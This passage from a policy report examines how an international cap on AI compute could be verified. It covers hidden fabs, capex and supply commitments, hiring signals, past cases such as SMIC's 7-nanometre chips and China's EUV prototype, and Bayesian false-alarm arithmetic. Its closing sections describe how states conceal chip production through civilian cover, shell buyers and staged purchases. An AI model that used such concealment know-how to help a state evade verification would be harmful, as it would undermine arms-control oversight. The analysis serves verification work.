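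The bureau keeps these rules narrow because it wants to restrict advanced chips without disrupting the much larger trade in ordinary ones. Patel and his co-authors think this is unrealistic in China and recommend treating all Chinese fabs as interchangeable. A compute cap could take a middle course by requiring states to declare connected and neighbouring fabs as one complex. Inspectors would then need access to every building in the complex and would have to compare the number of wafers entering it with the number of finished chips leaving it.

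### Could a state hide a fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten base their view that a covert frontier fab is infeasible today on the size and complexity of the plants. This is convincing for a commercial fab, which has to make enough chips to pay for its machines. A government could settle for a much smaller one. Half a million accelerators a year, with one H100-sized die each, would require:

- 500,000 ÷ 30 working dies per wafer = about 16,700 wafers a year, or 1,400 a month
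- 500,000 ÷ 6 working dies per wafer = about 83,000 wafers a year, or 6,900 a month

The first line assumes that half of the dies work, and the second that only one in ten do. Either output is small compared with the 50,000 wafers a month that a large fab produces. Scaling down in proportion, 1,400 wafers a month would need only four lithography, etching, deposition and implantation machines. In practice the fab would need at least one of every specialised type, so several dozen machines is more realistic. They might fit into a few thousand square metres of cleanroom and use five to ten megawatts. By these rough estimates, an ordinary factory building could be big enough.

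Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert fabs would become more feasible if smaller amounts of computing power became dangerous. A single wafer could provide more than enough working dies for sixteen accelerators, the limit in the MIRI draft. However, they argue that a hidden data centre would still be harder to find than a fab of corresponding size, so enforcement would fail first at data centres.

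A small covert fab would be difficult to equip and run. The government would need machines from a few suppliers, a steady supply of chemicals and spare parts, and engineers who had made such chips before. At present, these requirements are better evidence for Koopmanschap and Barten's claim than the size of the building. The claim is weaker for a country that makes its own machines. According to DIGITIMES, one of SwaySure's fabs reportedly uses only Chinese machines from SiCarrier.

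A state could also build underground, but the digging would be hard to conceal. A space of 5,000 square metres, 25 metres high, would require removing 125,000 cubic metres of rock, which takes up about one and a half times as much room once broken. Trucks carrying 15 cubic metres each would need about 12,500 trips to remove it. The fab would also need power lines, vents and a way to get rid of its heat. Radar satellites can sometimes measure the ground sinking above an excavation. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten survey, only Scher and Thiergart's includes geophysical sensing, which might detect the digging through vibrations in the ground. Using an existing tunnel or mine would avoid most of the digging.

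The simplest way for a state to hide chip production is to put it inside a known fab. The state could add machines to a declared building, or use part of a plant for simple chips to make advanced ones, without changing anything outside. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors compare declared fabs with their design plans to find secret rooms, and that they watch for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials. Yet only three of the eight proposals include fab inspections, while six include satellite surveillance, which would do little to detect a production line hidden inside a known fab.

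## Spending plans and hiring

A production line inside a known fab may not be visible in satellite images, but someone has to pay for its machines and hire people to run it. Outsiders can track both spending and hiring, because listed companies report their spending every quarter and most chipmakers advertise jobs. However, chip companies now spend so much that the cost of a surge could go unnoticed in the totals.

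### From board approval to finished capacity

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings and machines. A chipmaker's directors first approve a sum for new capacity, which is only permission to spend. Managers also give investors guidance, a forecast of the cash they will pay out during the year. The company signs purchase commitments, pays deposits, and pays most of the rest when the machines arrive. When the machines are ready for use, the company starts to depreciate them, spreading their cost over their working lives. A jump in depreciation therefore confirms that new capacity is ready, but too late to give much warning.

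TSMC publishes most of these figures. The table follows them through 2026.

| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Guidance for 2026 | $52–56 billion |
| 10 February | Board approval | $44.96 billion |
| 16 April | Guidance narrowed | High end of $52–56 billion |
| 12 May | Board approval | $31.28 billion |
| 16 July | Guidance raised | $60–64 billion |
| 11 August | Board approval | $29.44 billion |
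| 15 October | Guidance unchanged | $60–64 billion |
| 15 October | Cash paid, January to September | $40.64 billion |

The three approvals total $105.7 billion, far more than TSMC planned to spend in the whole year. Such a gap is normal. In 2025 the board approved $68 billion in four steps, some of it for 2026 or later, according to 3DTested. TSMC spent about $41 billion that year, judging by the increase of up to 37% reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC forecasts 2026 sales to grow almost 30%, capex to expand* (2026).

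Cash payments are uneven too. The nine-month figure comes from Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, which reports third-quarter payments of $13.84 billion. To meet its guidance, TSMC would have to pay $19 billion to $23 billion in the fourth quarter. A shortfall could result from late deliveries just as easily as from a change of plan.

VectorShift (2026), summarizing TSMC's January call, reports that money invested in 2026 would bring volume production in 2028 and 2029. TSMC's capex therefore runs two to three years ahead of output. The company publishes board approvals on the day of the meeting, so observers learn the approved amount almost at once.

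TSMC discloses few details about the purpose of its spending. The board's February approval covered advanced and older processes, packaging and construction, but TSMC did not name the fabs, according to Evertiq's *TSMC board approves $45 billion for capacity expansion* (2026). In May the company allocated $21.0 billion to process capacity and equipment and $10.3 billion to property and leases, according to Washinmura's *TSMC Board Approves $31.28 Billion Capital Budget for Advanced Process Equipment* (2026). Between 70% and 80% of the 2026 budget was for advanced processes, but accelerators brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to MarketBeat.

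A small line for accelerators would barely change these totals. Assuming advanced capacity costs $250 million for every thousand wafers a month, a line producing 6,900 wafers a month would cost about $1.7 billion, less than 3% of TSMC's 2026 budget. That line could supply half a million single-die accelerators a year with only one die in ten working. Analysts' forecasts for TSMC's 2027 budget range from $75 billion to $90 billion, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*, and the $15 billion difference is almost nine times the cost of such a line. TSMC was also trying to build and equip about 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five.

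Public announcements can also come well after a company starts preparing. In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). That leaves 15 to 20 months, less than the two to three years Wei gave for construction alone, so TSMC must have started the work or prepared a building before it announced the fab.

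### Nvidia's purchase commitments

Nvidia designs accelerators but owns no fabs. It contracts with other companies for wafers, packaging and memory, and reports the total value of these supply commitments about a month after each quarter ends.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| 25 January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| 26 April 2026 | $119 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | $279 billion |
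| 25 October 2026 | $390 billion |

The first two figures come from Fortune (2026) and the last from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The commitments grew almost eightfold in one year, and memory accounts for most of the recent growth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) notes that the commitments had typically covered wafer processing and packaging at TSMC as well as HBM.

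These contracts are much more specific to accelerators than TSMC's capex is, because data-centre products bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue. But those products include networking equipment and ordinary server processors, which also need memory. Nvidia does not publish how much of the $390 billion is for HBM.

The October figures also show when Nvidia expects to pay:

- $69 billion by the end of January 2027
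- $203 billion in the following fiscal year
- $92 billion in the year after that
- $26 billion later

Three months earlier, the amount due in the year to January 2028 was $87 billion, so Nvidia more than doubled it in one quarter. An observer could see from this that Nvidia was preparing for much higher output in 2027. The company had already told investors this, and its forecast was an innocent explanation for the purchases.

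Even here a surge might be hard to see. Nvidia's figures allow a rough estimate of what half a million of its newest accelerators would add:

- In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt campus in Ohio could hold about 1.5 million accelerators.
- At Nvidia's estimate of $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt, this is about $113,000 per accelerator, including its share of the networking and other equipment.
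- Nvidia expects production costs to be about 28% of revenue next year, or $32,000 per accelerator.
- Half a million accelerators would therefore require about $16 billion in purchases.

That is 4% of the October total, or about a seventh of the increase since July. Analysts would struggle to distinguish it from Nvidia's ordinary growth.

Purchase commitments also don't always lead to chips. In its report for the July quarter, Nvidia (2026) explains that it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before it places firm orders. Other agreements bind it even if it can't sell the product. In its report for the April quarter, Nvidia (2026) says the American ban on H20 sales in April 2025 led to a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations. An analyst who had counted those commitments as future accelerators would have overestimated later production.

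Nvidia's payments to help suppliers expand may be more informative than its total spending. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging firm Amkor. It also reports a plan for the substrate maker Kinsus to increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the previous level. In both cases, the buyer, supplier and part are known. A buyer trying to hide its purchases would have no reason to publish such deals, but the supplier might have to explain its new factory to shareholders.

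### Cloud companies and state funds

Cloud companies spend more than anyone else in the industry. Kress expected the five largest to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Part of this goes to land, power equipment and ordinary servers, but chips and networking make up most of the cost of a new AI site. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $60 billion, of which Nvidia could receive $40 billion.

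Huang says developers often secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee part of the lease and power payments at the Ohio campus. The first of nine buildings should be ready in the fiscal year that starts in February 2028, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). The guarantee came 18 to 29 months before that building was due. Server purchases come much closer to the date the accelerators start running.

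Spending on data centres shows where somebody plans to use accelerators, but not where the accelerators will come from. A state planning to use smuggled or diverted chips would need the same buildings as one planning to make new chips.

State funds are harder to link to any particular chip. China set up the third phase of its national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. At the end of that year, the third phase put about 164 billion yuan into two other investment funds, which would choose companies to support. An outsider could tell from the first figure that China wanted a larger chip industry, but not which chips or fabs the money would pay for.

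American grants are more specific. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing, and the government publishes the recipient, the site and the planned technology. But it did not finalise TSMC's $6.6 billion award for Arizona until November 2024, when the first fab there was already starting commercial production. Companies often begin building before they receive public money, so a grant can come too late to be a useful warning.

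The lead times in this comparison are approximate. The first three come from company statements and reported schedules, and the last is an estimate.

| Spending | Recent amount | How far ahead of use or output | How specific to accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer's purchase commitments | $390 billion (Nvidia) | A few months to about three years | High for Nvidia, but includes other data-centre products |
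| Cloud companies' capex | Nearly $800 billion in 2026 | Months for servers, two to three years for sites | Moderate, and silent on where the chips come from |
| Chipmaker's capex | $60–64 billion in 2026 (TSMC) | Two to three years | Low, because the same fabs make phone processors |
| State chip fund | $47 billion (Big Fund, third phase) | Often three years or more | Very low |

### Higher prices and longer contracts

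Spending can rise without any increase in the number of chips. The adjustment is simple:

**growth in quantity = (1 + growth in spending) ÷ (1 + growth in price) − 1**

Futurum's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers had received notice of AI server price increases, in some cases of more than 15%, because memory had become more expensive. Cloud spending is expected to rise 62.5%, from $800 billion to $1.3 trillion. If all of that spending went on goods whose prices had risen by 15%, the quantity bought would grow by 41% (1.625 ÷ 1.15 − 1). If prices had risen by 40%, it would grow by only 16%.

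Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt rose from about $18 billion for the H100's generation to $25 billion for the next and $40 billion for the newest, partly because newer systems are much faster and contain more Nvidia parts. Dividing total spending by an old price per chip would therefore overestimate the number of accelerators, while ignoring the higher speed would underestimate their computing power.

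Longer contracts distort Nvidia's commitments in a similar way. The total more than tripled between April and October 2026, partly because the company was signing up for memory several years ahead. The payments due before the end of January 2027 give a better idea of the current pace:

- April: $95 billion over 40 weeks, or $2.4 billion a week
- July: $92 billion over 27 weeks, or $3.4 billion a week
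- October: $69 billion over 14 weeks, or $4.9 billion a week

The weekly rate roughly doubled. Even this increase may be partly an illusion, because buyers usually confirm orders for the coming weeks before those for later months, and prices were also rising. Nvidia forecast about $37 billion in production costs for the last of these quarters, so a large part of the $69 billion was probably for later products or deposits.

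### Delayed and cancelled fabs

Spending plans give false alarms when companies abandon them. In March 2022, Intel announced two large fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, and expected to start production in 2027. It postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, more than three years after the announcement, although the German government had offered almost €10 billion in aid.

Other companies kept building, but much more slowly. In January 2022 Intel promised production in Ohio in 2025. Three years later, with construction under way, it moved the date to 2030 or 2031. Samsung planned to open a fab in Taylor, Texas, in the second half of 2024, then delayed the opening to 2026 while it looked for customers. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, giving the fab a use it didn't have when construction began.

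These delays mostly came from weak demand or too little money. A government determined to break a cap would care less about either, so it would probably cancel projects less often than companies do. Commercial cancellation rates are more useful for judging how often an observer would raise a false alarm about an honest company.

### Hiring for a fab

A new fab needs different people at different times. To allow for recruitment, the estimates below add three to six months to the lead times calculated earlier.

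| Stage | Typical roles | Months before the first accelerators run |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Permit specialists, cleanroom designers, construction managers | 29–58 |
| Before machines arrive | Gas and water engineers, installation managers, process engineers | 21–38 |
| Before volume production | Shift technicians, yield engineers, test and packaging specialists | 8–14 |

The first roles a fab advertises are nearly the same for every kind of fab. Advertisements for packaging specialists are a better clue, especially if they ask for experience with HBM stacks or large interposers and the company has never made accelerators. If observers needed three months to recognise the pattern, these advertisements would give 5 to 11 months of warning.

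Some staff must start much earlier because they train at another fab first. TSMC began sending newly hired American engineers to Taiwan in 2021, often for a year or more, while its first Arizona fab was under construction. Commercial production started more than three years after the first group left. Training on this scale is hard to keep secret because hundreds of people move abroad with their families, and most have no reason to hide it.

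Visa requests can show that a fab project has reached its later stages. In the summer of 2023, TSMC wanted to bring experienced workers from Taiwan to help install machines in Arizona, and a local union asked Congress to block about 500 visas. Production began a little over a year later. The US Department of Labor also publishes quarterly data on employers' applications for H-1B visas, a common permit for skilled workers, including the job title and workplace. The data don't cover L-1 visas, which are used for transfers within a company, so a chipmaker with foreign fabs could bring in many of its own engineers without appearing in the data.

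A fab that hires former service engineers from equipment makers may expect to lose outside support, or may already be trying to keep its machines running without it. ASML, Applied Materials and other suppliers keep service engineers near their customers. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, and suppliers withdrew staff. If a supplier advertises for a lithography engineer in a town with no known fab, there may be an undisclosed one nearby.

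### How well job advertisements predict output

*Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?* (Gutiérrez, Lourie and colleagues, 2020) found that, among listed companies in general, those that increased their online job postings tended to perform better afterwards. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for chipmaking, so there is no measure of how often fab job advertisements lead to output or turn out to be false alarms.

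Recruitment can be a misleading sign that a company will run an advanced fab, as the Chinese chipmaker HSMC shows. Founded in Wuhan in 2017 with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan, it hired dozens of engineers from TSMC and appointed a former TSMC research chief as its head. It also obtained an advanced ASML machine, which it used as security for a loan. The money ran out, the local government took over in 2020, and HSMC dismissed its staff the next year without having made chips commercially.

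A lack of job advertisements does not rule out a surge either. TSMC hires thousands of people in a normal year, so it could staff a small accelerator line without an unusual number of vacancies. A company could also advertise for "memory engineers" without mentioning HBM, use a recruitment agency, or keep old advertisements online to collect applications. In 2021 Taiwan told recruitment websites to remove advertisements for jobs in China, which probably made some Chinese recruitment harder to see. In 2025 Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of recruiting engineers through a company registered in Samoa.

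### State financing and secrecy

If a government paid for the surge, most of the financial signs could disappear. The chipmaker would not need to give investors guidance, publish a list of commitments, or borrow through public bond sales like Nvidia's $25 billion sale in June 2026. A ministry could put the money under a broad heading such as industrial policy or defence, and a state-owned company could buy the machines.

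A listed chipmaker such as SMIC would still have to report its capex, but the government could give the new line to a separate private company or allow SMIC to stop reporting. A sudden end to SMIC's reports would itself look suspicious, but analysts would no longer know how much it was spending. Huawei is already privately owned and doesn't publish its purchase commitments each quarter as Nvidia does.

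Spending is harder to hide when it goes abroad, because foreign suppliers still record the sales. Patel and colleagues could estimate the Huawei-linked network's spending on foreign equipment even though many of its companies were private. Secret payments to domestic suppliers would not appear in foreign suppliers' records.

Hiring would also become harder to follow. A government could assign engineers from state companies and universities, forbid them to update their online profiles, and recruit the rest through personal contacts, as Chinese recruiters reportedly did for the country's EUV prototype. Finding good people this way might take longer, since fewer would know about the jobs. Former colleagues could still notice when several specialists in the same narrow field left their jobs within a few months without naming a new employer.

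## How reliable the signs have been: past cases, false alarms and concealment

Nobody can measure how often these signs would reveal a secret production surge, because no state has ever broken a compute cap. The closest comparisons are four recent episodes: an open boom in accelerators, a Chinese chip process that outsiders confirmed by taking products apart, a secret lithography project, and a product that Nvidia stopped making and then restarted. All four became public, so the sample leaves out projects that stayed secret, and the recognition lags calculated here are probably shorter than the true average.

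### The accelerator boom of 2023 to 2025

The companies involved in this expansion advertised it, so it has no real recognition lag. It does show which public figures moved first.

| Date | Public event |
|---|---|
| 24 May 2023 | Nvidia forecasts $11 billion in revenue for the quarter to July, when analysts expected about $7 billion |
| 20 July 2023 | TSMC says its CoWoS packaging is short and that it will roughly double capacity |
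| October 2023 | SK Hynix says it has sold all the HBM it can make in 2024 |
| July to September 2024 | Recorded sales of H100s and H200s peak at 791,000 |

The first three entries come from company statements, and the last comes from *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

The clearest early sign was Nvidia's sales forecast. It gave almost no warning of the first extra accelerators, because it covered a quarter that had already begun. But it came more than a year before sales peaked, so an observer who missed the start of the expansion could still have anticipated most of it.

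Lithography orders and chipmakers' capex fell during the first phase of the accelerator boom, so anyone waiting for a rise in machine orders would have missed it. ASML's new orders fell from about €31 billion in 2022 to €20 billion in 2023. TSMC's capex fell from $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in each of the next two years. Demand for phones and PCs had slumped, which left fabs with spare capacity to make accelerators.

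Sales of a single product can also mislead observers. According to IFP's figures, sales of Nvidia's H100s and H200s fell to 127,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and 23,000 in the fourth, 97% below the peak, because customers had moved to the company's newer Blackwell accelerators.

### SMIC's 7-nanometre chips

SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips in Shanghai since July 2021, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. After a 7-nanometre chip appeared in a Huawei phone, CSIS pointed out that American officials had designed export controls to keep SMIC and Huawei from making chips more advanced than 10 nanometres. Outsiders used teardowns to confirm what SMIC was doing. In a teardown, engineers buy a product, open the chip and measure its structures.

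| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 October 2020 | A customer announces a successful test chip on SMIC's N+1 process |
| July 2021 | A chip for mining Bitcoin goes into production |
| 22 September 2021 | The mining company describes the chip on its website |
| 20 July 2022 | The first teardown becomes news |
| 12 July 2023 | Research firms predict a Huawei phone with a 5G chip made by SMIC |
| 29 August 2023 | Huawei releases the phone |
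| 4 September 2023 | A teardown identifies the phone's chip as SMIC's |

The mining company was MinerVa, and SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* gives its dates. TechInsights, the Canadian teardown firm that bought the chip, described it in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. The recognition lag was 10 months, counting from the website entry. By then SMIC had been producing the chip for a year, so the warning time was about minus 12 months.

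A more attentive observer could have done better by following public reports. In October 2020 the chip designer Innosilicon announced that it had taped out a chip on SMIC's N+1 process, meaning it had finished the design and sent it to the fab. *China's chipmaking giant SMIC's N+1 process makes tape-out breakthrough* (2020) reported this in English within days. SMIC's co-chief executive had already said that N+1 was close to 7-nanometre technology in power and stability and did not need EUV machines, according to CnTechPost's *SMIC achieves breakthrough in 7nm process* (2020). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese SMIC Tapes Out First N+1 ‘7 nm’ Chip* reported that mass production of Innosilicon's chip might be a year away, and MinerVa's chip went into production after nine months.

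For this reason, Clarke argued in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that people in the industry had fully expected the discovery and only lay readers were surprised. On that view, there were nine months of warning.

But the tape-out was weak evidence at the time. SMIC itself did not call N+1 a 7-nanometre process, as Clarke noted in *China's Innosilicon tapes out on SMIC's 'nearly-7nm' process*. The mining chip may not even have used N+1, since SemiAnalysis attributes it to a later version, N+2.

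Recognition was much faster in 2023. The Financial Times had reported in October 2022 that Huawei might return to 5G phones (Mo, *Is Huawei preparing a return to 5G smartphones?*). In July 2023, three research firms expected SMIC to make the chips (Kirton 2023, *5G support set to return to Huawei smartphones*). Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August (ChinaTalk 2023, *Huawei’s Breakthrough*). The advertised specifications did not describe the processor (TechCentral), but TechInsights traced it to SMIC's N+2 process within 24 hours of starting its analysis, and the result was published six days after the phone's release.

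The research firms made their prediction seven weeks before the phone came out, but by then the chips were probably well into production. A wafer spends three to four months in the fab, so SMIC must have started the first wafers by about May.

A teardown can identify the process used to make a chip but not the size of the production line. Abt, in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, explained on TechInsights' behalf that a chip's internal structures do not reveal which machines made it. He expected SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity to be very limited. A year later, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, thought SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month. In early 2025, CSIS put the figure at 20,000.

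Estimates of yield differed just as much. CSIS's sources said that 20% of SMIC's Ascend dies worked, while the Financial Times had reported about 40%. At 80 dies per wafer, with the whole line making Ascend chips, those yields would give 320,000 and 640,000 working dies a month, respectively. Outsiders had identified the process in a day but still disagreed about its yield 18 months later.

The mining chip was also poor evidence that SMIC could make accelerators. It measured 19.3 square millimetres, compared with 666 for an Ascend die, and a large die is far more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random and 20% of Ascend dies have none, about 95% of the mining chips would have none (0.20^(19.3/666)).

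### China's EUV prototype

China built its EUV prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, but parts of the effort were visible for years. Most of these dates come from a Reuters investigation carried in Daily Sabah's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025):

- **2019:** China starts a recruitment drive for chip specialists working abroad, with signing bonuses of at least 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).
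- **Early 2025:** The team completes the prototype, which generates EUV light but makes no working chips.
- **March 2025:** A state optics institute in Changchun advertises "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers.
- **March 2025:** CSIS quotes an investor who describes Huawei's EUV laboratory in Shenzhen and says the new site is visible on Google Earth.
- **April 2025:** ASML's chief executive says China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology.
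- **17 December 2025:** Reuters reports that the prototype exists.

If "early 2025" means January to March, the recognition lag was between eight and a half and eleven and a half months. The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, so the report still gave outsiders two to five years of warning.

Mass production could take even longer. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its machines appeared in 2019. China can copy a technology that already works, so it may need less time. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) also judged that the prototype would change little in the near term.

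The public evidence was inconclusive because each piece was also consistent with ordinary research. China had openly said that it wanted its own chip industry. A former head of light source technology at ASML was working at a state institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. But patents do not show whether a complete machine works. The project's recruits used false names, and Huawei kept its teams apart so that few employees knew what the others were doing. Reuters learned about the prototype from people with knowledge of the project. A journalist could have used patents, advertisements and satellite images to decide where to start asking questions.

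### Nvidia's H200 restart

Although this case involved no state secrecy and the press followed it almost week by week, the public information was wrong or out of date several times.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell H200s to approved Chinese customers |
| 31 December 2025 | Nvidia has reportedly asked TSMC to make more, starting in the second half of 2026 |
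| January 2026 | Jensen Huang says H200s are already "flowing through the line" |
| 5 March 2026 | Nvidia has reportedly halted production after about 250,000 chips |
| 17 March 2026 | Huang announces a restart |

The schedule in SiliconANGLE's December report (2025) was months too slow. According to another report, LexisNexis' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, Nvidia would take orders for new capacity from the second quarter. But IFP dates production of the 250,000 chips to between early January and early March.

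Nvidia could not have made these chips from scratch in two months, since HBM alone takes more than six months. It probably already had memory and partly finished wafers, or the count includes chips started in 2025. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026) reports a claim that Nvidia could rebuild the H200 supply chain in about three months, which also seems possible only with parts already in stock. An observer who assumed the full lead time for a working fab would have expected the chips in autumn 2026.

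The number became public about two months after production began, when the chips already existed. Anyone who wanted to act before Nvidia had made a quarter of a million accelerators would have had to act on Huang's January remark, which gave no quantity.

On 17 March, 12 days after the news of the halt, Huang said that Nvidia was starting up H200 production for China and that the outlook had changed within a couple of weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026).

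Production was also a poor indicator of use in China, and an observer who counted each new H200 as an accelerator running there would have raised a false alarm. The Chinese authorities had allowed three companies to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has received POs from Chinese customers*. But Nvidia had not delivered any by the day of Huang's announcement, Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026) reported. IFP estimated that Nvidia could have about 950,000 H200s in stock.

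### How a good sign produces false alarms

A sign can appear in most surges and still usually be a false alarm, because surges are rare and growing companies, which can show the same sign, are common. Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change an observer's mind. Nobody has published false-alarm rates for the signs discussed here, so the numbers in this example are invented.

If a state breaks a cap in 100 of 2,000 comparable years, the prior chance of a surge is 5%. If an unusually large HBM order appears in 70% of the surge years and 10% of the others, it gives 70 correct alarms and 190 false ones. The chance of a surge after such an order is then 70 ÷ 260, or 27%.

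Suppose a second sign, an order for advanced packaging machines from a firm that has never made accelerators, appears in 60% of the years with a surge and 10% of the years without one. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, both appear in 42 years with a surge (60% of 70) and 19 without (10% of 190). The chance of a surge then rises to 42 ÷ 61, or 69%.

Waiting for the packaging order removes most of the false alarms, but the observer then misses 28 of the 70 surges that the HBM order revealed. If the packaging order comes five months after the HBM order, the observer also loses at least half of the eight to ten months that a working fab needs.

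Whether to wait for a second sign depends on the response. If missing a surge is *k* times as harmful as a false alarm, it makes sense to respond once the chance of a surge exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). Asking a government to explain an order does little harm. If missing a surge is ten times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the threshold is about 9%, and the HBM order alone is enough. Sanctions against an innocent state do much more damage. If that mistake is as bad as missing a surge, the threshold is 50%, and the observer needs both signs.

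### Signs with the same cause

The 69% figure is correct only if the two signs are unrelated in years without a surge. But strong demand for AI can cause both. Memory makers receive large orders, packaging lines fill up, and new firms buy packaging machines because they expect to profit.

Suppose that packaging orders still appear in 190 of the 1,900 years without a surge, but that 114 of these are years that also had a large HBM order. Both signs then appear in 42 years with a surge and 114 without one:

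| What the observer has seen | Years with a surge | Years without | Chance of a surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Large HBM order | 70 | 190 | 27% |
| Both orders, unrelated | 42 | 19 | 69% |
| Both orders, driven by the same demand | 42 | 114 | 27% |

In this version the packaging order adds nothing. Once the HBM order has appeared, it is equally likely (60%) with a surge and without one. The general rule is easiest to write in odds, where A is the first sign and B the second:

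**odds after both signs = prior odds × (chance of A with a surge ÷ chance of A without) × (chance of B given A with a surge ÷ chance of B given A without)**

If the signs are unrelated, the odds are 1/19 × 7 × 6, or 42 to 19, which is a 69% chance. If common demand drives both orders, the last factor falls from 6 to 1. A real surge would also link the orders, because a state needs both memory and packaging. If 90% of the surges with an HBM order also had a packaging order, the count would be 63 against 114, and the chance would rise to 36%, still far below 69%.

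IFP found that wafers, HBM and packaging were all oversubscribed at once in 2026. TSMC's chief executive had put demand for 3-nanometre wafers at three times capacity, Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory, and Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's packaging output for the year. These were not three independent signs of a surge, because they all reflected the same boom.

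News reports can also share a single source. TrendForce's article on the H200 halt cites Reuters, which cites the Financial Times. The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output* reports the same Financial Times story, which was based on two people's accounts. Coverage by several outlets was therefore no better evidence than the original article.

An observer should therefore look for a second sign that a boom would not cause, such as a missing environmental permit or a buyer who cannot name a product for the parts it has bought. Either is more useful than another full order book.

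### How a cap would change the arithmetic

A cap on output would make an unusually large HBM order a stronger sign of a surge, because few honest companies would have a reason to place one if legal output stopped growing. Suppose such orders appeared in 1% of the years without a surge instead of 10%. They would then give 70 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so the chance of a surge after this sign alone would be 79%.

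As with lithography machines, a smaller market would also make the order easier to notice. If a cap cut Nvidia's supply commitments by nine-tenths from their October 2026 level, the purchases for half a million accelerators would equal 41% of those commitments instead of 4%.

Declarations would also help, because an analyst today has to guess how much memory an honest company needs. Under a cap with declared baselines, each party would state how many accelerators it planned to make, of which design and at which fabs. Inspectors could compare orders with these figures and ask about any difference without first working out whether demand for AI explained it.

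A state that expected to break the cap would have a reason to overstate its production in its baseline declaration, so that a later increase stayed within the declared figure. Inspectors would have to check the first declarations against past purchases and output at the end of a boom, when the records are hardest to interpret.

Outsiders might also have less market information. Investors pay for much of the research on memory prices and packaging capacity, and they would lose interest in an industry that could not grow. Companies could stop reporting figures that no longer affected their share price. ASML stopped reporting its orders even during the boom. If outsiders then noticed the HBM order in only 20% of surges, seeing no order would lower the chance of a surge from 5% to 4%, compared with less than 2% if they noticed it in 70% of surges. An agreement could prevent this loss of information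 by requiring suppliers to report directly to inspectors.

### Civilian cover, shell buyers and staged purchases

Concealment weakens a warning sign by making it appear less often during a real surge or by making it look like ordinary business. China's efforts to get around export controls include examples of both, although the companies involved were evading a ban on purchases, not a cap on production.

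Civilian cover works because most chipmaking machines have more than one use. Patel and colleagues claimed in 2023 that SMIC had bought machines ostensibly for 28-nanometre production and used them to make 7-nanometre chips. Most etching, deposition and inspection machines suit either process, so the orders looked normal. Only the stated purpose was false, and nobody could check it without visiting the fab.

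A company can use shell buyers to hide that an order is for it. Huawei built up its stock of TSMC-made Ascend dies this way, according to CSIS's sources. The EUV project sometimes used chains of intermediaries to hide who was buying parts. A supplier has less reason to be suspicious of several modest customers than of a single large one.

A buyer can stage its purchases by spreading orders over time so that none stands out, or by buying well before it needs the goods. According to CSIS's sources, two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought American machines while they still could. They told the suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometres and had no connection with Huawei. Some of the machines stood idle because the two companies had too few customers. In late 2024 SMIC negotiated to buy the machines it needed, and the sale closed in early 2025.

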